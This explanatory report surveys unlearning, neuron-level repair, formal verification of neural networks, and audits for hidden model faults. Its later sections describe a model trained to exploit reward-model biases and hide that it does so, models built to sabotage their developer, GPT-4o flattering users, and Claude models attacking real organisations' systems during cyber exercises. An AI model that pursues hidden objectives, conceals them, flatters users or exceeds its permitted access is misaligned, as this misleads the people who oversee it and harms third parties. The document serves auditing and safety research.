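Removing knowledge should depend more on where it is stored, and some evidence supports this. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found attention heads whose removal took away a particular capability. Facts are harder to remove. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on Shone and Dunlap's work, the researchers erased 15 of 18 test facts by changing between 44 and 273 neurons for each. When they suppressed the neurons that helped the model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model lost the fact and gave a plausible wrong answer, naming another Latin American writer, Jorge Luis Borges.

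Neurons may also be too large a unit to remove. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) compared switching off neurons active mainly on unwanted material with switching off individual weights, which it chose by multiplying the activations at either end of each. Switching off individual weights worked far better, though gradients were better still for finding where to intervene.

### Neurons that can carry a repair

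In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons responsible for a failure with the neurons best suited to repairing it. They studied three models that wrote code for outdated versions of software libraries. In one case, a library had removed a setting called "loop" from a function, but the model still included it.

For each failure, they calculated a patch that could change any neuron in the chosen layers and that corrected every wrong token. They then compared the neurons that contributed most to the patch with those that attribution ranked highest. The overlap (the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either) averaged 0.15 to 0.20 and never exceeded 0.29 in 1,332 cases. Two unrelated lists would have an overlap of about 0.02, so attribution is informative but does not identify the best neurons to change.

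Attribution depends on what a neuron contributes now, but a patch can change that contribution. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 3 on the failing input. A's output weights lower the right token's lead over the wrong one by 2 per unit of activation, so A contributes −6. B's weights have no effect on either token, so B contributes 0. Attribution therefore points to A. But changing either neuron's output weights to add 2 to the lead per unit of activation would raise the lead by 3 × 2 = 6. If A is also active on a lot of unrelated text and B rarely is, B is the better place for the repair.

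Gu and colleagues built a repair method, ASTRA, around this difference:

1. Run the model on a correct solution and find each token whose score is not at least 5 above that of its strongest rival.
2. Rank neurons by the size of their direct contribution to the difference between the two tokens, in either direction, and select a small set of them.
3. Solve one system of equations for changes to these neurons' output weights that would correct all the failing tokens together.
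4. Run the repaired model again and correct what is still wrong, for up to ten rounds.

The tests used 622 Python and 708 Rust tasks. Each repair method received a description of the new interface and a solution to a reworded version of the task. The repaired model then had to solve the original task without the description.

| Method | Tasks solved, average | Time per repair |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20.1% | – |
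| Low-rank fine-tuning | 35.8% | 1.3 s |
| AlphaEdit | 38.7% | 5.4 s |
| STAR | 48.4% | 5.8 s |
| ASTRA | 66.7% | 2.7 s |

Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights, and STAR is an earlier method that edits neurons chosen by attribution. Fine-tuning was the fastest method, so the argument for editing here depends on its success rate. That argument is weaker for one model, OxCoder-9B, where fine-tuning beat both AlphaEdit and STAR and nearly equalled ASTRA on the Python tasks.

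How the patch was calculated mattered more than which neurons were chosen. Correcting the failing tokens one at a time lowered ASTRA's success rate by 34.2 percentage points, because each correction partly undid earlier ones. Requiring a lead of only 1 instead of 5 lowered it by 31.4 points. Replacing the ranking in step 2 with a gradient-based one lowered it by 11.0 or 8.1 points, depending on which of two such rankings was used.

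ASTRA therefore only partly reconnects locating a fault with repairing it. Its ranking works better because it measures the direct path through which the patch will act, and high-scoring neurons need smaller changes. This supports using attribution to choose where to make a repair, but not assuming that the chosen neurons caused the fault. The ranking significantly outperformed both alternatives in three of six combinations of model and programming language, and made no significant difference on OxCoder-9B.

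The repairs had some side effects on held-out programming problems, where the similarity of the models' code to reference solutions fell by 0.1% and 2.0% in the two larger models and by 4.1% in the smallest, which had a billion parameters. Gu and colleagues repaired each failure separately, starting from the original weights each time, so these figures don't measure the effect of thousands of successive ASTRA repairs.

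An engineer making successive repairs would also have to locate the faults again, because one round of patching changed the list of highest-ranked neurons by 10% to 17%. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines the same problem in further training, which can change a model so much that an earlier analysis of its parts no longer applies.

Two other projects try to connect locating something in a model with removing it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses activation patching on 128 pairs of prompts to choose parts of the model, then uses attribution to select the most influential weights inside them and changes only those. The patching results therefore support only the choice of parts. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a test in which the researchers know which weights contain the knowledge to be removed, so they can check whether a method changes the right weights and compare it with one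 that has been given their location.

### Knowledge that is hidden and not removed

Developers use unlearning to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. They usually train the model to do badly on text about the subject, then check that it fails a test on it. In their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined published models trained this way and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

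The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. As 新智元 reports, some of the models scored close to 25% when asked to choose a letter, which is what guessing would give. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

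The methods hid knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the model's internal calculations. For two such methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised how often the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In other models, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and later layers then suppressed it. Training had multiplied the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text by 3 to 50, and by hundreds in one method. In several of the models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

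Other studies recovered knowledge without looking inside the model. Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost. Accuracy on other facts, which could not be deduced from those, returned to 88% of its original level. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft study that used only different questions and carefully designed prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests, a maximum rather than an average.

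Hiding a fault may be enough when it is an ordinary mistake that nobody is trying to bring back. It is a poor safeguard against an attacker, particularly one who can download the weights and fine-tune them, and later training for another purpose might also undo it. An engineer who wants to know whether a repair removed the fault should therefore test the model with new question formats, examine its activations, and test it again after a small amount of fine-tuning. Nine of the 23 models did better on the probability test, but that alone does not show that the knowledge was gone.

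### Repairs with a proof

For small networks, an engineer can sometimes calculate a repair guaranteed to work on every input in a range. Gu and colleagues mention methods from before language models that computed provably correct changes to networks. The principle is easiest to see when the engineer changes only the last layer.

Suppose a network has one neuron, whose activation is x − 2 when the input x is above 2 and zero otherwise. The output is twice the activation. The specification requires the output to be at most 12 for every x from 0 to 10, but at x = 10 it is 16. Lowering the last weight from 2 to 1.5 reduces that output to 12. The repaired network's output is linear from x = 0 to x = 2 and from x = 2 to x = 10, so its largest value must occur at one of those endpoints. The outputs at 0, 2 and 10 are 0, 0 and 12, so checking these three inputs proves that the repair works for every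 input in the range. Reducing the last weight by 0.5 is the smallest change to that weight that meets the specification.

With more neurons and outputs, the requirements at the ends of the pieces become a list of linear inequalities. A standard solver can find the smallest change to the layer that satisfies them all, or prove that none exists. ROME also solves an equation exactly, but only for one key at one layer, so there is no guarantee about how the model will answer a reworded question.

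The calculation gets harder as the network grows, because each neuron can add another bend. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off have more than a million possible combinations, and each combination that occurs in the range adds a separate piece to check. The method also needs a specification as exact as "at most 12", which nobody has for most of what a language model writes.

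## Proving that a network behaves as specified

The repair at the end of the last section could be proved correct by checking three inputs because the network had only one neuron. Formal verification aims to provide such proofs for larger networks. A specification here consists of a range of inputs and a condition that the output must meet throughout that range. A verification program proves that the condition always holds, finds a counterexample (an input in the range that breaks it), or reaches its time limit without an answer.

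A proof covers every input in the specified range, including the infinitely many between any two tested inputs. It does not cover inputs outside that range or conditions that nobody wrote down.

### Following ranges through a network

The basic technique, bound propagation, passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. Its two neurons use the usual function that turns negative sums into zero, which is called ReLU:

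a = ReLU(2x − y)

b = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = a − b

The specification requires the output to be at most 2.5.

1. The sum 2x − y is smallest at x = 0, y = 1 and largest at x = 1, y = 0. It lies between −1 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2.
2. The sum x + y − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output can't exceed the largest a minus the smallest b, which is 2. It can't fall below the smallest a minus the largest b, which is −1.

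Since 2 is less than 2.5, the network meets the specification on every input in the range. The proof took little more arithmetic than running the network twice.

Now suppose the output must also stay above −0.8. It does, because its true minimum is −0.5, at x = 0.5 and y = 1. But the calculated lower bound is −1, so this method can't prove it. That bound combines a = 0 with b = 1, and no input produces both.

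### Loose bounds and splitting into cases

The problem is easiest to see in a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The output is always 0. Bound propagation gives a range from −1 to 1, because it bounds each term between 0 and 1 without tracking that both come from the same x.

Better tools keep a formula for each neuron as well as a range. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) always lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. When a tool subtracts one term from the other, the 0.5x cancels and the range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. The choice of line affects the range: using 0 as the lower line is also valid, but it gives −1 to 1 again.

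Splitting into cases removes the error. If x is negative, both terms are 0. If x is positive, both terms equal x, and x − x = 0. In each case the neuron follows one straight line, so the tool can use the exact formula. Splitting on a and b in the earlier network also gives the exact minimum of −0.5.

With 300 neurons that might be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid most of these by splitting on one neuron at a time, recalculating the bounds, and dropping any case in which the bounds already prove the condition. They can also split the input range, which works well when there are few inputs. But cutting each of five inputs into 100 pieces already produces 10 billion boxes, and a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs.

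No method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a specification is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is easy, because anyone can run the network on it. Finding one is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. Katz and colleagues turned each clause into a small piece of network:

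clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r))

If 1 means true and 0 means false, this gives 1 when at least one alternative is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. A fast way to verify every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. This concerns the worst case, and the networks people train can be much easier to verify.

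### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers had trained networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a wrong answer in an encounter that was not simulated.

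The system uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers restricted the time to nine values and the previous advice to five, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network therefore takes only the other five inputs. It has 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

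Reluplex checked ten properties, some on many of the networks and some on only one:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
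| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
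| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 6 hours |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. There had already been signs of this discrepancy in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 came from an error in the specification. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later learned that this was acceptable.

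The number of cases stayed far below the theoretical maximum. For property 3, Reluplex split about 1,240 times per network on average. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often settled the remaining neurons.

Katz and colleagues also proved that small changes to an input would not change the advice, but only around particular inputs. Around one of five chosen points, no change of up to 0.025 in each input value could alter the advice, but some change of up to 0.05 could. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks, because the proof requires comparing two copies of the network.

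### What current tools can prove

Verification has become much faster since then. Researchers compare their tools every year at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. The 186 problems included property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, and property 6, which had taken it 50 hours.

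The 2026 results appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines splitting with straight-line bounds like those above and adjusts the bounds' slopes automatically. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

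The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone says little about what a tool has proved. The largest network classifies photographs, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. In another set, a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A solve rate also counts violations as successes. The 2025 results for α,β-CROWN separate the two:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
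|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Recognising malicious software | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The tool settled every sentence problem, but 60% of those properties were false. The rows don't isolate the effect of size, because time limits differ and the designers of the last set removed problems a simple method could prove.

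A better comparison comes from six image classifiers that a 2026 entrant trained to be easy to verify. On one dataset, with changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of 10,000 images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The wider network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images (85.4% against 83.5%), but the tool could certify its answer on fewer images (60.3% against 66.0%). Timeouts also rose with width on a second dataset, from 2.4% to 4.0%. With changes of up to 8/255, the timeout rates hardly differed, so width doesn't always make a proof harder.

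How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights are arranged. A tool called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour. It rewrites the network so that more neurons switch between on and off.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and a newcomer, Agate, gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The rules discourage guessing by awarding 10 points for a right answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

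The organisers can easily catch false claims of a violation by running the network on the counterexample. False claims of a proof are harder to catch, and some benchmarks include hidden counterexamples to expose them. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding can also undermine a proof, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round every result. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a specification on one machine but not on another. Reluplex monitored its own rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. An engineer can allow for small rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter condition than required, provided the margin covers them.

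### Transformers and language models

The 2026 competition's image-classification set for transformers contains two networks, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The designers made them narrow and only two or three layers deep, and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. The problems allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255. Llama 3.1 8B, the language model in several earlier experiments, is more than 100,000 times larger.

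The competition includes problems about sentences, but their proofs cover only a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the list into one of two classes. One such network recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in that box, but it doesn't apply to a rewording whose list falls outside it.

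Several features of large language models make proofs difficult. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, too many to check one by one. Attention multiplies activations together, which quickly widens the bounds on their values. Even if each layer only doubled the width of the bounds, 32 layers would increase it by a factor of more than four billion, and the final bounds could not rule out any output token. Ladner and colleagues note that the team behind NeuralSAT is now working towards a kind of bound suited to large GPT models.

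Understanding a circuit could make a proof much shorter. Suppose a network contains 300 pairs of neurons like ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), each pair with its own x. Bounding each neuron's output separately shows only that the total lies between −300 and 300, and a tool that splits on the sign of every x could have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases. Someone who notices that each pair cancels can prove that the total is 0 in 300 short steps.

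In a trained network the pairs would not cancel exactly. If each left a remainder of up to 0.01, the proof would have to allow for a total of 3, or 10,000 with a million pairs. The real total may be far smaller, because the pairs depend on the same few inputs and their worst cases seldom coincide. But the proof can use that fact only if it also explains the remainders. So a circuit that accounts for almost all of a behaviour, like the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, is a good diagnosis but not yet a proof, because the thousands of neurons outside it might matter on some untested input.

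### Proofs about how a model was run

Some guarantees concern the servers that run a model, not whether its answers are right. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for processing encrypted data and for showing that the data is readable only inside servers that can be proven trustworthy. The tools protect users' secrets and could help protect the model's weights from theft.

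A proof of correct execution would go further and establish that a particular output came from a particular model and input. It could expose a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model, or a server that corrupted the calculation. It would not catch a fault in the weights. When Qwen3 got the teacher's weekly income wrong, such a proof would have shown only that Qwen3 did compute the wrong total.

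### No formula for "honest"

To prove that a network's answer is itself good, we have to specify what "good" means. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how to specify this for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. Nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a person.

Most of the competition's image problems don't raise this question, because they require only that similar images get the same label. That requirement is useful against tampering, but a network that labels every image "cat" satisfies it.

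Honesty is even harder to specify. A rule that a model must never state a falsehood would need a formula for the truth of any sentence. The rule could instead require the model's statements to match what it internally represents as true, but the formula would then have to find this representation in the activations, and researchers still disagree about what individual neurons mean.

Some requirements on a language model are exact, such as producing valid program code or never deleting a file, but ordinary software can often enforce them from outside the model. For example, if the operating system denies an agent permission to delete files, nobody needs to analyse the network's billions of weights to prove that it won't delete one.

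Seshia and colleagues similarly recommend that engineers specify the whole system instead of the learned component, for example by requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from every object. That condition is easy to write, doesn't mention the network, and is closer to what people care about. Reluplex proved that certain situations always lead to the advice "strong right", but not that an aircraft following that advice avoids a collision.

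Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a companion competition for this kind of problem, in which a network steers a physical system and the tools must verify how the two behave together. VNN-COMP also includes some simple examples. In one set, the designers built the equations of motion into the network and asked whether the system would stay safe whatever state it started in. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. The systems had two to six variables.

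The hard part is then describing the surroundings. Seshia and colleagues point out that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. A traffic model that allowed for any behaviour would keep producing false alarms, because some imaginable driver can always cause a crash. The researchers suggest proving safety under stated assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives. The proof holds only while those assumptions are true, so the car needs a safe response for when they fail.

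### The case for building on proofs

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI systems more capable than people. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Checking a proof takes little computation and does not require trusting whoever wrote it. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and run the program only if a simple checker accepts the proof.

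"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) does not propose proving much about language models directly, because their inner workings look "far too messy". It proposes that AI discover useful algorithms, perhaps inside a neural network, and then rewrite them as ordinary code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Hardware would run only code with such a proof. In the paper's example, a terrorist uses AI to make a virus. The design program, the data centre's chips and the DNA synthesis machine would each require a proof of safety, so the attack would be blocked at several points.

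This plan avoids part of the computational problem, because the NP-completeness result applies to arbitrary networks, and an AI that writes a program could choose a structure that is easy to prove things about. The step that depends on AI's programming ability also looks more realistic than it did in 2023, since a verifier written largely by AI came second in the 2026 competition.

The specification remains the weakest part. Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write it with help from AI, starting with goals that are relatively easy to state, such as preventing access to a computer without valid credentials, and leaving requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. Their DNA example is already difficult, because proving that a molecule is harmless requires a model of human biology. If the model is wrong, the molecule could be dangerous despite a flawless proof. It would be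 easy to prove that a system refuses any sequence on a list of known pathogens, but that rule would miss a new one.

The assumption that a network can be rewritten as code is also a large one. A translation network with billions of weights may depend on countless small regularities of language, and code that reproduced them all might be as hard to understand as the weights. Shorter code would be easier to verify but might translate worse. To stop a determined attacker, the hardware rule would also have to cover nearly every powerful chip, and a mathematical proof can't ensure that it does.

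These objections apply to proof as a complete solution, but much less to proofs about particular parts of a system. An engineer could leave a language model unverified and prove that the program controlling its permissions never lets it access a laboratory's DNA synthesiser. That program could be short, and its specification would not have to define what makes an answer good.

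## How well investigators find planted and real faults

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is free of hidden faults, so developers have people or AI agents search for them. If a search finds nothing, the model may be sound or the investigators may have missed something. Researchers can measure how often investigators miss faults by planting a fault and giving the model to people who do not know what the fault is.

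### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known trial of this kind in 2025. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of writing whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. Reward models automatically score answers during reinforcement learning, and an answer can exploit their biases to get a high score without being good.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the model acquired this objective. It first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47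 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It also acted on the remaining five, which it had only read about, and this showed that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

Four teams had up to three days to find the objective behind the model's odd habits, without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective by searching the data, examining sparse autoencoder latents and writing prompts designed to elicit hidden information. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

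Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The three winners also had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which of the two they needed.

### Automated investigators

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic therefore automated the game later in 2025. Its investigator agent could converse with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%.

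Repeating an investigation helps less when the fault is real. If ten independent attempts each have a 13% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one will succeed. But the engineer doesn't already know the cause of a real fault, and so must test the explanations to find out which, if any, are right.

The automated game also helped show what the winning human teams had needed. Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the fictional study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

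Testing an auditing tool on one planted objective gives limited evidence of how well it works on others. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, and an agent that can audit them with different combinations of tools. The agent did best with tools that only question the model from outside, although tools that examine its activations sometimes helped. Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, perhaps because the documents described the behaviour in words the model could repeat. Models trained more effectively not to confess were also harder to audit.

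*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models, identified the three that would sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag the two benign ones. By the formula for clean test results, catching three out of three is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 63%. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal what they did, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would catch models that hide their aims.

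### Turning activations into text

Most tools for examining activations produce lists of latents or neurons that someone then has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produces a few short paragraphs of ordinary text instead. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The better the rebuilt version matches the original, the more information the description must contain:

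score = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.8 and the rebuilding error is 0.24, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair in two parts:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.
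2. The two then train together on new activations, without summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to reduce its error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor's error is lower. The final scores were 0.6 to 0.8.

The first part is necessary because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. In early experiments without it, some pairs scored better while their descriptions became garbled.

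### Whether the descriptions are true

The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, so the two copies could develop a private code that hides information in ordinary-looking words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, although these changes would probably have broken a private code.

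The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. So the description had captured something that influenced the model, though not its whole plan.

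The descriptions contain many false details. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An engineer can check claims about a passage against its text, but not claims about what the model suspects or intends, so the researchers look for repeated themes and then test them by other means.

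One such test led to the cause of a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred early to the language the model would eventually use and almost never to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and found such examples in the fine-tuning data. Retraining without these examples would show whether they were the whole cause.

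The researchers then returned to the model from the auditing game. They trained the autoencoder on general text, without the documents about the fictional study, and gave it to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent had no access to the training data and found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the autoencoder's descriptions succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

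This is a clear improvement, though the agent still failed more than five times out of six. The figures cannot be compared with the 13% from 2025 because the agent, its tools and the grading had all changed. The descriptions helped the agent connect odd habits to one objective, but did not significantly increase the number of habits it found.

It is less certain that the descriptions came from reading the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already held knowledge of the fictional study, and it might have produced the descriptions from that knowledge without using the activations. But autoencoders trained on a later layer named specific biases and not the idea of reward-model bias, so the descriptions seem to have depended on what was in the activation.

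Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The first group often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once. The second group treated the fine-tuning data as the likely source of the fault and mostly searched in the wrong place.

The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. For a long agent run, the engineer has to choose which parts to examine.

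### GPT-4o's flattery

Investigators of a real fault do not know its cause in advance and may never be sure they have found it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had looked good in tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

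OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. In a longer, more specific account, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This explanation is plausible because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

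OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then began restoring the previous version of the model on 28 April. The rollback worked without a diagnosis and showed that the update had introduced the fault, but not which change was responsible. Finding that out would have meant training versions with some changes left out. With four changes there are 16 combinations, and each might need several runs to rule out chance. For the longer term, OpenAI planned to revise its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery.

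### The bugs in Claude's servers

The faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 were outside the weights, so examining the model would not have revealed them. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

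There were three bugs, though the investigators were looking for a single cause. Besides the misrouted requests and the stray foreign characters, there was a bug in the compiler, which translates the server's code for a particular chip. Before picking each token, the server uses a fast approximate search to narrow the choice to the most probable ones. The compiled version of this search sometimes dropped the most probable token. The three bugs affected different models and server platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

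None of the repairs required retraining. FAUN.dev, a news site for software developers, reports that Anthropic corrected the stray characters on 2 September and made the main routing fix on 4 September. Anthropic fixed the compiler problem for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. The last routing fix, on Amazon's cloud service, came on 18 September. Anthropic also replaced the approximate search with an exact one.

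The causes are much more certain here than in OpenAI's case, because an engineer can check whether a request reached the right server, or run the faulty search and the exact one on the same numbers and compare the results. The hard part was noticing the failures and separating them. After that, the engineers could use ordinary debugging.

### Claude's attacks on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them access. The models repeatedly wrote that the internet they had reached was simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they had probably attacked real targets by mistake.

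Its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a fourth incident. A second search covered 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed more closely, and found no other incidents as severe.

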